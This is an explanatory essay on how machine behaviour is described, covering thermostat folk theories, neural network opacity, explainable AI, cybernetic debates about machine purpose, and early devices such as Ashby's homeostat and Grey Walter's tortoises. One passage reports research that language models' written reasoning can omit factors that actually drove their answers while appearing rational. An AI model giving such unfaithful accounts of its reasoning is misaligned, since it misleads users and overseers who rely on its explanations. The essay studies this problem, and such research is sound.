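# Describing Machine Behaviour in Terms People Can Understand

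## What are the different ways to describe a machine, and why does the choice matter?

People can describe the same machine in several ways. A mechanistic description explains a machine by its physical or computational parts and how they act on one another, such as the silicon and current in a chess computer. A functional description names the job each part does, such as searching for moves or scoring them, and leaves open what the part consists of. A mental description uses words that normally apply to people, such as belief, goal, intention or emotion. A chess player uses one when saying that the computer wants to capture the queen. Engineers and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether statements about a machine's purposes and beliefs can be true or are only a manner of speaking. The argument matters in practice now because people rely on computer systems too complex for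 anyone to follow part by part.

### One thermostat, three descriptions

An older room thermostat is simple enough to describe completely. It contains a coil made of two metals bonded face to face. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the coil winds or unwinds as the room temperature changes. The coil's free end carries a small glass tube that holds a drop of mercury and has two wires entering at one end. When the room cools, the coil turns and tips the tube, the mercury runs down and joins the wires, and a current (typically at 24 volts) opens the furnace's gas valve. As the room warms, the coil turns back and the mercury rolls away from the wires. The mercury's weight holds the tube in each position slightly longer than the coil alone would, which keeps the furnace from switching on and off too often. A lever on the front rotates the coil to change the temperature at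 which the tube tips.

A repairer can use this mechanistic description to work out why a thermostat that hangs crooked switches at the wrong temperature. But the description includes no target temperature and no notion of comfort. If someone wires a thermostat backwards, so that it heats a hot room, its metal and mercury still obey the same physics. We can call that thermostat faulty only if we know what thermostats are for.

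In functional terms, the coil is a sensor, the lever sets a target, and the tube is a switch. Together they provide negative feedback, a form of control in which the gap between the present state and a target state drives action that reduces the gap. The same description fits an electronic thermostat with no moving parts in its sensor, and a car engine's thermostat, in which a pellet of wax melts and pushes a valve open. A functional description also helps a repairer locate a fault. If the furnace starts when the repairer joins the two wires by hand, the furnace works and the fault is in the sensing or the switching. But someone who knew only the function of each part wouldn't know that the device must hang level, or that its mercury makes it chemical waste.

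In mental terms, the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and turns the furnace on when it thinks the room is too cold. Householders talk this way unprompted. The anthropologist Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed people in Michigan who spoke of the thermostat "feeling it is too cold", and inferred that they pictured "a little person with a switch". This picture predicts much of what the thermostat does. For example, a lamp placed under the thermostat will make the room go cold, because the thermostat "thinks" the room is warm. But people can't tell from the picture alone where it stops being accurate. A person who wanted a warm room would shut the window, or light a fire when the gas failed, and only someone who knows the mechanism can be sure that the thermostat will do neither. The computer scientist John McCarthy nevertheless argued that we can properly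 ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat.

### Intelligible and faithful

A description is intelligible if its intended reader can follow it and use it to predict or correct the machine. It is faithful if it matches what actually produces the behaviour. These are separate demands, which Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) call "Meaningful" and "Explanation Accuracy" in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. They warn that the two can conflict, since a detailed and accurate account may be of no use to its audience, while a short and clear one leaves much out.

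Many people have a theory of the thermostat that is easy to understand but doesn't match how it works. They think the dial works like a tap or gas pedal, so that turning it further makes the furnace produce heat faster. The furnace runs at one rate, and the dial only determines when it stops. Kempton, who named this the valve theory, estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans hold at least part of it. This rough estimate rests on long interviews with 12 people, a survey of 43 students in Massachusetts, and a Welsh study of 38 houses in which 62% of the residents asked thought a cold house would warm up faster with the dial at full.

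The valve theory is more useful than one would expect. It correctly implies that a higher setting burns more fuel, although the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. One woman told Kempton that her husband, who held the more accurate feedback theory, had wrongly concluded from it that turning the heating down at night saves nothing, because the furnace must then reheat the whole house. His theory correctly described how the thermostat switches the furnace on and off, but it did not cover heat loss.

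How people adjust a thermostat is weak evidence of which theory they hold. Kempton used thermostat records from New Jersey to link the valve theory to a house where someone changed the setting at least hourly through the waking day, but could not interview the occupants. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* used a year of radiator settings from 47 flats. It classed 49% of households as behaving like people with a feedback theory because they adjusted the heating when the outdoor temperature changed, although Kempton had derived the same habit from the valve theory.

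A wrong theory of the thermostat wastes some fuel and effort, but a wrong theory of a program used in a courtroom does more harm. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's reasoning. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful to how the program reached its prediction.

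For a description that is faithful and not intelligible, the standard example is the complete list of numbers inside a neural network.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, or numerical codes for the words of a sentence. The program passes these numbers through layers of simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with brain cells. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (a number that fixes how strongly that connection counts), adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. For example, a unit with inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 and weights of 2 and −1 gives 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are called its activation. The final layer gives the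 answer, which in an image classifier might be a score for "cat" and another for "dog", and in a language model is a probability for each fragment of text that might come next.

A training program sets the network's weights, which start out random. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and calculates for every weight whether a small increase or decrease would shrink the error. It then adjusts all the weights accordingly and repeats the process with more examples an enormous number of times. A modern system has millions of neurons and trillions of weights, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*.

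*Understanding understanding* (2020) writes a whole neural network as a single formula, y = N(x, W), where x is the input, W the weights and y the output, and points out that for any given network one can write out the function and read off each weight. Yet in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), the AI researcher Timothy Lillicrap and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording report that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They contrast this with the code that sets up and trains the network, which fits in under 100 lines and which students learn in an ordinary course.

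Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to the length of the description needed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. No one knows a compact way to judge a position in Go, despite centuries of instruction books. Image classifiers seem to be closer to Go. Engineers had found it hard to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller versions were no easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the networks are complex because the world is. An adult knows many separate facts about balloons, such as that they are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. No rule generates these facts, and a network that recognises balloons has to store something similar.

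The length of a full mathematical description is only part of the problem, because a reader with unlimited patience would still lack an explanation. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, grant that one could in principle write out a language model as one giant mathematical function, but hold that this alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. On their account, a mechanistic explanation identifies the component parts, their effects on one another, and the organisation that produces the behaviour, and so shows where an intervention would change the result. A table of weights does not identify these parts. The weights also depend partly on accidents of training. *Understanding understanding* notes that a network trained from a different random start, or on the same examples in another order, will finish with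 different weights. If both versions recognise cats, comparing their weights one by one will not show what they have in common.

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) concedes that some trained networks may have no satisfying description, but says it is reasonable to expect at least a description shorter than a list of all the weights and activity values.

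### The black box and explainable AI

A black box is a system that people know only by what goes in and what comes out. The thermostat is one for most owners, which helps explain why the valve theory survives. Kempton reports that people choose the feedback theory on their own once they can see the system operate. Seeing inside a neural network does not make its operation clear in the same way. In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) count two kinds of system as opaque: those whose owners keep the workings secret, and those whose workings anyone may inspect without learning how the system gets from input to output. They add that how opaque a system is depends largely on who is looking at it. To most patients, a doctor is a kind of black box that turns symptoms into a diagnosis, and a few high-level indicators from the tests are enough explanation. Another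 doctor can follow the technical reasoning from each result to the conclusion.

Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain what AI systems do. Phillips and colleagues trace the demand for explanations to systems that evaluate loan applications, recommend jail sentences or contribute to medical diagnoses, and to laws such as the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitle people to information about the reasoning behind certain decisions. The field also aims to help developers find faults and to give users grounds for trusting or distrusting a system. These audiences need different explanations. Phillips and colleagues also ask that a system recognise cases it was not designed for. For example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it can find no bird.

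Researchers distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, since a system can reach the right diagnosis and come with a false account of how it got there. Checking whether an explanation is faithful to the system's actual process is difficult because researchers can inspect every weight but can't see which ones amounted to the reason for a decision. They therefore use indirect tests, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results can vary with the task and the model, so measuring faithfulness remains unsolved. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) explains that one branch of the field, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the mechanisms themselves.

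### Should the description match human understanding?

This leaves open whether explanations should describe machines in terms people already understand, such as familiar concepts, reasons, beliefs and goals, when the machines may not work that way.

Some people argue for describing machines in terms of beliefs and goals because no other description is usable. Nobody explains a vote or a broken promise by listing the neurons that fired. The philosopher List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, draws a parallel with computers, which we can describe as electricity in microchips, as software, or in some cases as agents pursuing goals. On this view, wanting explainable systems is a reason to build them with stable states that work like beliefs and goals, so that explanations in those terms are true. Unless systems are built this way, the argument is weak, because a usable description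 can still be false, as the valve theory is.

Others apply mental terms to a machine only where those terms help predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires the intentional stance, and held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system. List finds this definition too dependent on the interpreter. He treats successful prediction as evidence that a system really is an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive but is not the ability itself. The evidence is strongest when no other explanation will serve, so there is little evidence that a thermostat is an agent, since negative feedback explains everything it does.

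The case against such terms is that they mislead. Many language models write out steps of reasoning before they answer, and the text often reads like a derivation. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that this text can omit factors that affected the answer, and warns that its apparent rationality raises readers' trust without justifying it. Psychological tests can also mislead, because psychologists interpret a child's score using what they already know about children, which may not apply to a language model. Millière and Buckner recount how GPT-3, an early language model, did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether a child can track someone else's false belief. When another researcher made small changes to the stories, its performance fell sharply.

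The remaining answer is yes, but only after someone has invented new terms. Lillicrap and Kording imagine an "intermediate language" for networks and propose a demanding test of it: programmers should be able to use it to write a strong network directly, without training. Physicists found comparable terms for gases, using temperature and pressure to summarise the motions of countless atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this will work for brains, because brain cells, unlike the atoms of a gas, are not interchangeable. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, is more hopeful about artificial networks. One much-cited neuron seemed to respond at random to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, until Cammarata redescribed it as a detector of pointy objects. He now estimates that about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, as Hindustan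 Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported in October 2026. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that understanding some of what a neuron does does not guarantee a complete picture, since the same neuron may do something else when it fires in combination with others.

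## Can a machine have a purpose of its own?

In 1943 the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that some machines have purposes of their own, and that an observer can identify these machines by watching what they do. This differs from the natural view that a thermostat, for example, only serves the purpose of the householder who sets its temperature. Wiener and Bigelow had worked during the war on aiming anti-aircraft guns at moving aeroplanes. The project was unsuccessful, as *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing a gap, in this case between the target and the exploding shells. The three men's seven-page paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which Wiener named in a 1948 book.

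### Sorting behaviour from the outside

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, start with a choice of method. Their behavioural method looks at an object's output, meaning any change the object produces in its surroundings, and at how the output depends on the input, meaning any outside event that alters the object. It ignores how the object is built. Their functional method does the reverse, studying the object's structure and treating its dealings with the surroundings as incidental. (The term is awkward. "Functional" analysis in their sense yields a mechanistic description, and has little to do with naming the job each part does.)

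Animals and machines look very different under the functional method. Animals consist largely of proteins and conduct electricity by moving ions, while the machines of the 1940s were mostly metal and used electrons. A television receiver scanned its picture one point at a time, at about 20 million points a second, whereas a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working in parallel. Under the behavioural method, Rosenblueth and colleagues found the same broad classes of behaviour in both and arranged them in a tree.

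The classification starts with behaviour, defined as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and first divides it by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy of its own output. It is passive if the energy comes directly from the input, as with a thrown stone, or stays outside the object throughout, as with a soaring bird. The result depends a good deal on where one draws the object's boundary. A thermostat alone would be passive because it only controls the furnace's energy, but a thermostat and furnace taken together are active.

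Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. It is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. Rosenblueth and colleagues argue that not all machines meet this definition. People design roulette wheels to have no goal. A clock's maker wanted it to tell the time, and its motion is orderly, but on the paper's account that motion is not directed toward any particular final condition. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but someone can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how a gun works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful because the steering toward the ship happens inside the torpedo. Engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for machines of this kind.

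The paper next divides purposeful behaviour into behaviour with feedback and behaviour without it. Feedback here means negative feedback, in which signals from the goal cut back any output that would overshoot, as in the thermostat. A homing torpedo receives such signals all the way to the ship. A snake striking at a frog moves too fast for nerve impulses to travel from its eye to its brain and out to its muscles in time to change the strike. The paper calls only purposeful behaviour with feedback "teleological", from the Greek word for an end. It is not quite consistent, because it also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which would seem to leave the snake without a purpose. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reconciles the two statements by distinguishing a signal that only starts an action from one that keeps correcting it.

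This branch of the classification led to a medical hypothesis. Without enough damping, feedback makes a machine overshoot and oscillate in wider and wider arcs until it misses its target. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, do something similar when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The classification was useful for research because it let them use a known engineering fault to form a hypothesis about an organ, but that usefulness is not evidence that the machine has a purpose in whatever sense the patient does.

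The last division is between predictive and non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, and a bloodhound follows a trail, without predicting anything. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target, and shooting with a bow is of higher order still. Rosenblueth and colleagues guessed that rats and dogs cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might explain part of the gap between humans and other mammals. They could easily find both predictive and non-predictive servomechanisms, so some machines of 1943 ranked above the amoeba on this scale.

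### Keeping the word "purpose"

"May be interpreted" is a weak test, since people can interpret almost anything as directed at almost anything. Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledged this, calling the definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept because of voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses that goal, but not which muscles contract, how far or in what order. The researchers considered this a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. They thought it also explained why experiments on the brain's motor regions had revealed so little about voluntary movement: the experimenter's electrode activates the output pathways without activating a purpose.

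This is an odd defence of applying the word to torpedoes. It begins from a person's awareness of choosing, which an observer of inputs and outputs cannot see, and it gives no reason to think that anything similar happens in a machine. The better case rests on the narrower definition near the end of the paper, where teleological behaviour is behaviour controlled by its own error, the difference between the object's state at any moment and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". An observer can look for a difference that influences what the object does, but somebody still has to interpret a particular final state as the purpose.

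Rosenblueth and colleagues also wanted to separate purpose from the idea of a final cause, an end that brings about the events leading up to it. Scientists had rejected teleology mainly because it seemed to require causes that come after their effects, and the paper argues that in doing so they also discarded the useful notion of purpose. In the narrower sense, a teleological machine can be entirely deterministic. *The Engineering of Purpose* illustrates this with a toilet tank. Flushing lowers the float, which opens a valve, and the incoming water then lifts the float, which closes the valve. Every step has an earlier cause, and the causes form a loop.

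That is the usual modern explanation, but Rosenblueth and colleagues called purposefulness "quite independent of causality", a claim that Nahas finds very odd. He prefers to read it as a claim about methods, that we talk of causes when we study an object's insides and of purposes when we study its behaviour. On this reading, the problem of backward causes never arises. The physicist Donald MacKay later proposed a similar division between mental and mechanical language.

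### The exchange with Richard Taylor

In 1950 the journal *Philosophy of Science* printed three papers on the subject back to back: an attack by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's answer to the reply.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, examined the 1943 paper's definitions. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. The 1943 paper does not define the "correlation" that marks a goal, and Taylor took it to mean only that two things are mutually related. Taylor also found it hard to identify the goal of any lifeless object without tacitly bringing in a human purpose.

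The objections about stillness and correlation damage the broad definition but mostly spare the narrow one. A boulder in a stream changes its position relative to the water, but no error controls what the boulder does. A loose notion of correlation also does little harm if the error must control the behaviour. The difficulty of identifying the goal is more serious. Taylor paraphrased negative feedback as an arrangement in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object indirectly "to oppose whatever it is doing". There is no goal in that description, yet it fits the toilet tank well enough. If one can describe the arrangement without mentioning a purpose, then calling the result a purpose needs a further argument.

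Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with the example of a car that follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls was driving. They held that science can use the notion of purpose only if an observer can recognise purpose from the act, without speculating about what is inside the actor.

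The man in the road should jump whether a person or a mechanism is steering, because we would predict the same next few seconds for both cars. But the example is weaker support for the claim that the car has a purpose. When a person drives, we attribute the purpose to the driver, and when a mechanism steers, we might well attribute it to whoever installed the mechanism. The behaviour also doesn't always show what the purpose is. A driver who wanted to return the man's wallet would follow the same path as one who wanted to hit him, until the last few metres.

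Rosenblueth and Wiener also widened their classification, as Nahas notes, to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. This weakened the classification. The needle has no energy supply of its own and no separate part that detects north, so if it counts as purposeful, it is hard to see why a stone rolling into a ditch should not.

Taylor's second paper responded to the complaint, which Taylor thought fair, that Taylor had never explained what purpose is. On this account, an agent acts purposively when a desire for something and a belief that the action will help to get it together produce the action. The belief can be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold, even though he had never thought about it. Taylor added that agents do not have to observe their own behaviour to know what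 they are trying to do.

Taylor also thought the cybernetic idea was not new. More than thirty years earlier, Perry had reviewed almost the same thesis in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among the examples. Perry's own provisional definition was that an action is purposive when it is determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation, which requires more than self-correction.

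Part of this dispute is about the word "purpose". If purpose requires belief and desire, feedback alone does not supply it, and an engineer could accept this and speak of self-adjustment instead without changing the machine. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a difficulty that new vocabulary doesn't remove, which is that people pursue things that do not exist. A prospector may spend years looking for gold on a hill that has none, so no signal from gold can be guiding the search. Negative feedback can cope with a missing goal if the machine compares its state with a stored setting. A thermostat set to 30 degrees in a draughty house may run the furnace all winter without the room ever reaching that temperature. A torpedo that steers by a ship's noise has no such setting, so in an empty sea it has no error to reduce. Scheffler's objection therefore defeats a definition that requires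 signals from the goal, but not necessarily one that mentions only error.

Wimsatt (1970) observed in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* that the critics had attacked the behaviourism and the word "teleological", while both sides had accepted "feedback" more or less on intuition.

### Hans Jonas: whose goal is it?

In a 1953 critique of cybernetics, the philosopher Hans Jonas criticized, among other things, the phrase "final condition". By the second law of thermodynamics, an isolated system tends toward maximum entropy, roughly the state in which its energy is spread as evenly as possible. If a goal is whatever final condition a thing reaches, then everything has maximum entropy as its goal.

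Against the broad definition this is decisive. Whether it also defeats the narrow one depends on what "controlled by error" means. Take a hot brick in a cool room. The brick supplies its own energy, and to a good approximation its temperature T falls at a rate proportional to the gap between T and the room temperature R:

dT/dt = −k(T − R)

Here k is a constant that says how easily heat escapes. Now take an insulated box with a device that adds or removes heat in proportion to the gap between the box's temperature and a chosen setting S:

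dT/dt = −k(T − S)

The equations have the same form. In both cases, a temperature difference causes a change that reduces the difference, and someone who saw only the two temperature curves could not tell which came from the brick.

Bedau raises the same problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good* with a marble in a bowl. Philosophers had proposed two outward signs of a goal-directed system: it reaches the same state from many starting points, and it makes up for disturbances. The marble shows both, since it settles at the bottom wherever it is released and returns there if pushed. Demanding more complexity doesn't solve the problem, because other simple objects meet the stricter rules. A rule requiring at least two independent variables to govern the system would include a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature, and one requiring two independent restoring forces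 would include a steel bob swinging over a magnet.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed the condition that a system's own structure must bring about the balance between disturbance and correction. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that cuts the steam to an engine when it runs too fast. If the governor is disconnected, any spread of its arms is compatible with any engine speed. Bedau answers that the bowl also has a structure, and that the marble stops coming back if the bowl is shattered.

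This answer seems too quick. When a governor is disconnected, both it and the engine still work, but the link between the part that registers the error and the part that supplies the power is gone. Such a link can also carry false information. A lamp under a thermostat, for example, warms the sensor and leaves the room cold. A marble or a brick can't be misled in this way, because the displacement or the heat difference produces the correction directly. Even the most elaborate of Bedau's pendulums has no part that detects the error and uses it to switch a separate source of energy. If "signal" means a link of this kind, the entropy objection fails against the narrow definition, and neither the compass needle nor the brick meets that definition. But finding such a link requires opening the machine or interfering with it, so the purely behavioural method is no longer enough. The question of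 how far behaviour alone can serve as evidence still arises for modern measures of goal-directedness.

Jonas next took up the clock, which according to the 1943 paper has no final condition. Left alone, it does have one: the spring unwinds or the weight reaches the bottom, and the hands stop. We don't think of stopping as the clock's goal because we want to know the time, so we wind it up again. Rosenblueth and colleagues had judged the clock by its user's purpose but the torpedo by its own behaviour. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does little harm to the narrow definition, which never depended on the clock lacking a final condition. An ordinary clock fails that definition because it has no part that registers how far it is from stopping and acts on the result. A clock that corrects its hands against a broadcast time signal meets the definition, whether or not anyone is there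 to use it.

Jonas's objection to the torpedo is harder to answer. He argued that when a torpedo misses, it has missed our goal, and that it served a purpose without having one. The error signal is a fact about the torpedo, and a miss leaves the gap open whatever the admiral wants, but the gap doesn't reliably distinguish success from failure. Ships tow noise-makers to draw off torpedoes that home on sound. A torpedo that hits the noise-maker has closed its gap completely, but its owners still count it as a failure. Or suppose a technician crosses two wires, so that the torpedo steers away from every ship it hears and corrects any drift from that course. By the narrow definition, its goal is now to avoid ships, and it is achieving that goal.

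Bedau objects in the same way to treating every system that settles into a steady state as goal-directed, because a defective system would then simply count as directed to the wrong goal. This objection still holds. An account of the feedback can identify the state a machine tends toward, but calling the result a miss or a fault requires knowing which state the machine was supposed to reach. For a torpedo, the people who made it determine that state.

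At the end of the essay, Jonas argues that a guided torpedo has something like a sense organ connected to something like a muscle, but nothing that amounts to wanting. Animals want things because they have needs, and they have needs because they must constantly take in matter and energy to stay alive. A torpedo still exists when it is switched off, but an animal that stops entirely is dead, so its own existence is at stake in what it does. Jonas thinks purpose begins with this concern for one's own existence. *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) describes him as basing the reality of purpose on phenomenology, the study of experience as one lives through it, rather than on scientific explanation. Nahas finds that Jonas and other continental critics of the period shared the objection that cybernetics left out the agent, the individual from whom a purpose comes and who benefits when it succeeds.

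Bedau reaches a similar view by imagining a creature that keeps its balance with an organ built like a marble in a bowl. The marble moves as it would in any bowl, but here it has a function because its movement is good for the creature. Bedau concludes that a goal-directed system differs from a pendulum partly because its behaviour has value for something. The beneficiary can also be a user, so a steam engine with a governor qualifies because it benefits the people who run it. The torpedo would then have a purpose too, though still one that comes from its users.

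Jonas's requirement explains why a hungry animal that misses its prey has failed by its own standard, but it is less convincing as an account of purposes in general. People on hunger strike pursue a purpose that works against their own metabolism, and it is not obvious how a theory that starts from the need to stay alive can explain them. Jonas's contrast between an animal and a torpedo in storage also depends on how people have chosen to build machines so far. A machine that had to keep finding fuel, and fell apart for good when it found none, would have its existence at stake in much the way an animal does. Jonas would presumably answer that we know concern from the inside, by being alive, and that a similarity in mechanism doesn't show that the machine feels concern. If so, watching or dismantling the machine could not prove him wrong.

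## What did electrical models of the brain show about explaining behaviour?

People who build a machine know its parts, unlike people who only watch it. In the 1940s and 1950s, several British researchers tried to explain animal and human behaviour by building electrical devices that behaved in similar ways. Much of their reasoning came from Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist who published *The Nature of Explanation* in 1943, the same year as the cybernetic paper on purpose, and died two years later. Craik argued, according to *The Mechanical Mind in History* (Husbands, Holland and Wheeler, 2008), that the brain is a kind of machine that builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events.

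Craik used "model" to mean any physical or chemical system with "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates", even if it doesn't look like that process. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, whose pulleys and levers add together several regular motions, much as the effects of the moon and the sun add together in the tide, to give the height of the water on a future date. Craik thought reasoning works the same way. An engineer turns facts about a planned bridge into numbers, calculates with them, and turns the result back into a statement about whether the bridge will stand. On this view, explaining something means having a working model of it.

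Most of the machines described below were analogue, which here means that physical quantities in the model vary as the modelled quantities do. In an analogue computer, as Derksen (1964), a physicist who built electronic nerve cells at Leiden, put it in *Discussion*, voltages or currents are proportional to the variables of the problem and interact in the same way. A capacitor that loses its charge through a resistor is a simple case. Its voltage V falls toward a resting level V₀ at the rate

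dV/dt = −(V − V₀)/(rc)

where r is the resistance and c the capacitance. This is the equation of the hot brick in a cool room, with 1/(rc) in place of k. With a resistance of one million ohms and a capacitance of ten millionths of a farad, the circuit closes about 63% of the gap in ten seconds, so an experimenter can watch in under a minute what takes a brick hours.

However, the insulated box with its own heating device obeys the same equation, so an analogue can reproduce the course of a change exactly without showing which parts produce it. Craik allowed for this, since he required a model to work like the original only in the aspects under consideration. The mathematician Jack Cowan later had a similar reservation about the networks of idealised nerve cells that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. He wrote in *Neural networks* that the networks established the validity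 of making formal models of brain mechanisms, "if not their veridicality".

### Ashby's homeostat

Many of the British builders met at the Ratio Club, a small London dining club that started in 1949. Boden writes in *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises* that its founders had considered naming it after Craik. One member, W. Ross Ashby, was then director of research at Barnwood House Hospital in Gloucester, according to Husbands and Holland in *The Ratio Club*.

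Ashby had built his homeostat the year before. It consisted of four identical units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side of a central position. The angle of each magnet set the strength of a current, which went to the other three units and back to the magnet's own, and coils carrying these currents pushed the magnets round. Let x₁ to x₄ be the distances of the four magnets from their centres. If we ignore inertia, the first magnet moved roughly according to

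dx₁/dt = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + a₁₄x₄

and the others followed equations of the same form. Each a is the setting of one connection. Its size gives the strength of the push and its sign gives the direction. With some settings, all four magnets returned to the centre after a knock. With others, they drove one another to the ends of their range.

Ashby then added a second kind of feedback, which acted on the settings. When a magnet strayed too far from its centre, a relay moved a stepping switch in that unit to the next of 25 positions. Each position gave the unit a new set of connection strengths, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switches kept stepping until the magnets settled. The four switches allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When Ashby reversed a connection by hand or tied two magnets together, the switches stepped again, and the machine usually found settings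 that worked under the new conditions.

Ashby called such a system "ultrastable" and described it in the vocabulary of animal learning. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he trained the homeostat by forcing a magnet to its limit, which set off the switch, whenever one magnet did not respond to another as he wanted. He called this punishment. Malapi-Nelson argues in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015) that Ashby extended the scope of "the mechanical" to learning and adaptation, and that this later caused trouble for cybernetics.

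The homeostat showed that a machine can regain its balance after a change its designer never foresaw, without a plan or picture of the change. It is weaker evidence about how animals adapt, because it kept no record of settings that had worked before and had to search again when old conditions returned. Ashby also recognised that blind search is hopeless in a large system. If 100 parts each have an even chance of coming right, and all must come right at once, the search takes about 2¹⁰⁰ trials, a number with 31 digits. Ashby could confidently conclude that an animal with a brain of millions of cells must adapt in some other way, because he knew exactly how his own machine did it.

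### Grey Walter's tortoises

Another Ratio Club member, the physiologist William Grey Walter, joked that the homeostat was like a cat by the fire that stirs only when disturbed. During the war, Craik had visited him in Bristol to use his equipment and had suggested that the brain's electrical rhythms might be a kind of scanning. The robots Grey Walter built from 1949 moved around on wheels, and each had a photocell that rotated, scanning the room, until it found a light. He made them from war-surplus items and bits of old alarm clocks, and people called them tortoises because of their shells. Boden counts two valves, two relays, two motors and two condensers in each, the equivalent, in effect, of two nerve cells.

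A few rules set the speed of the tortoise's two motors according to the light. In the dark, the drive motor ran at half speed and the steering motor at full speed, so the tortoise wandered in loops. In moderate light, the drive motor ran at full speed and the steering motor stopped, so the tortoise headed for the light. In strong light, the drive motor stayed at full speed and the steering motor ran at half speed, which turned the tortoise away. When the shell hit something, it closed a switch and the tortoise backed off.

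Grey Walter hoped to go on to build a machine with some measure of curiosity, foresight, memory and "free-will in the sense of unpredictability". His example of free will was a tortoise placed between two equally attractive lamps. In a well-known philosophical story, a donkey between two identical bundles of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The tortoise never got stuck like this, because its turning photocell always met one lamp before the other. Saying that the tortoise "chose" a lamp correctly predicts that it will go to one of them, but doesn't explain that the outcome depended on where the photocell happened to be pointing.

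The tortoises also carried a small lamp, and in front of a mirror they performed a jerky dance. In *An Imitation of Life* (1950) Grey Walter explained that the lamp went out whenever the photocell received enough light, so when the tortoise approached its reflection, the lamp went out, the reflection vanished, and the lamp came on again. He remarked that an observer who saw an animal do this might take it as evidence of "some degree of self-awareness". Boden's explanation is that the tortoise was drawn to the reflected light, touched the mirror, backed away as it would from any obstacle, and was drawn in again. Both mechanisms were in the machine and perhaps both contributed, so even with a robot that had two valves, there is room for two explanations of one of its best-known performances.

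Grey Walter's tortoises were not the first robots to follow a light. Visitors to a Paris radio exhibition in 1929 could lead a mechanical dog about with a torch, and it barked when the torch came too near its nose. Boden classes the dog as a toy and the tortoises as models of simple nervous systems. The difference is that Grey Walter claimed that a few elements connected like his could produce such behaviour in an animal. The tortoise proves that these elements are enough to produce the behaviour, but finding out whether any animal uses them requires studying the animal.

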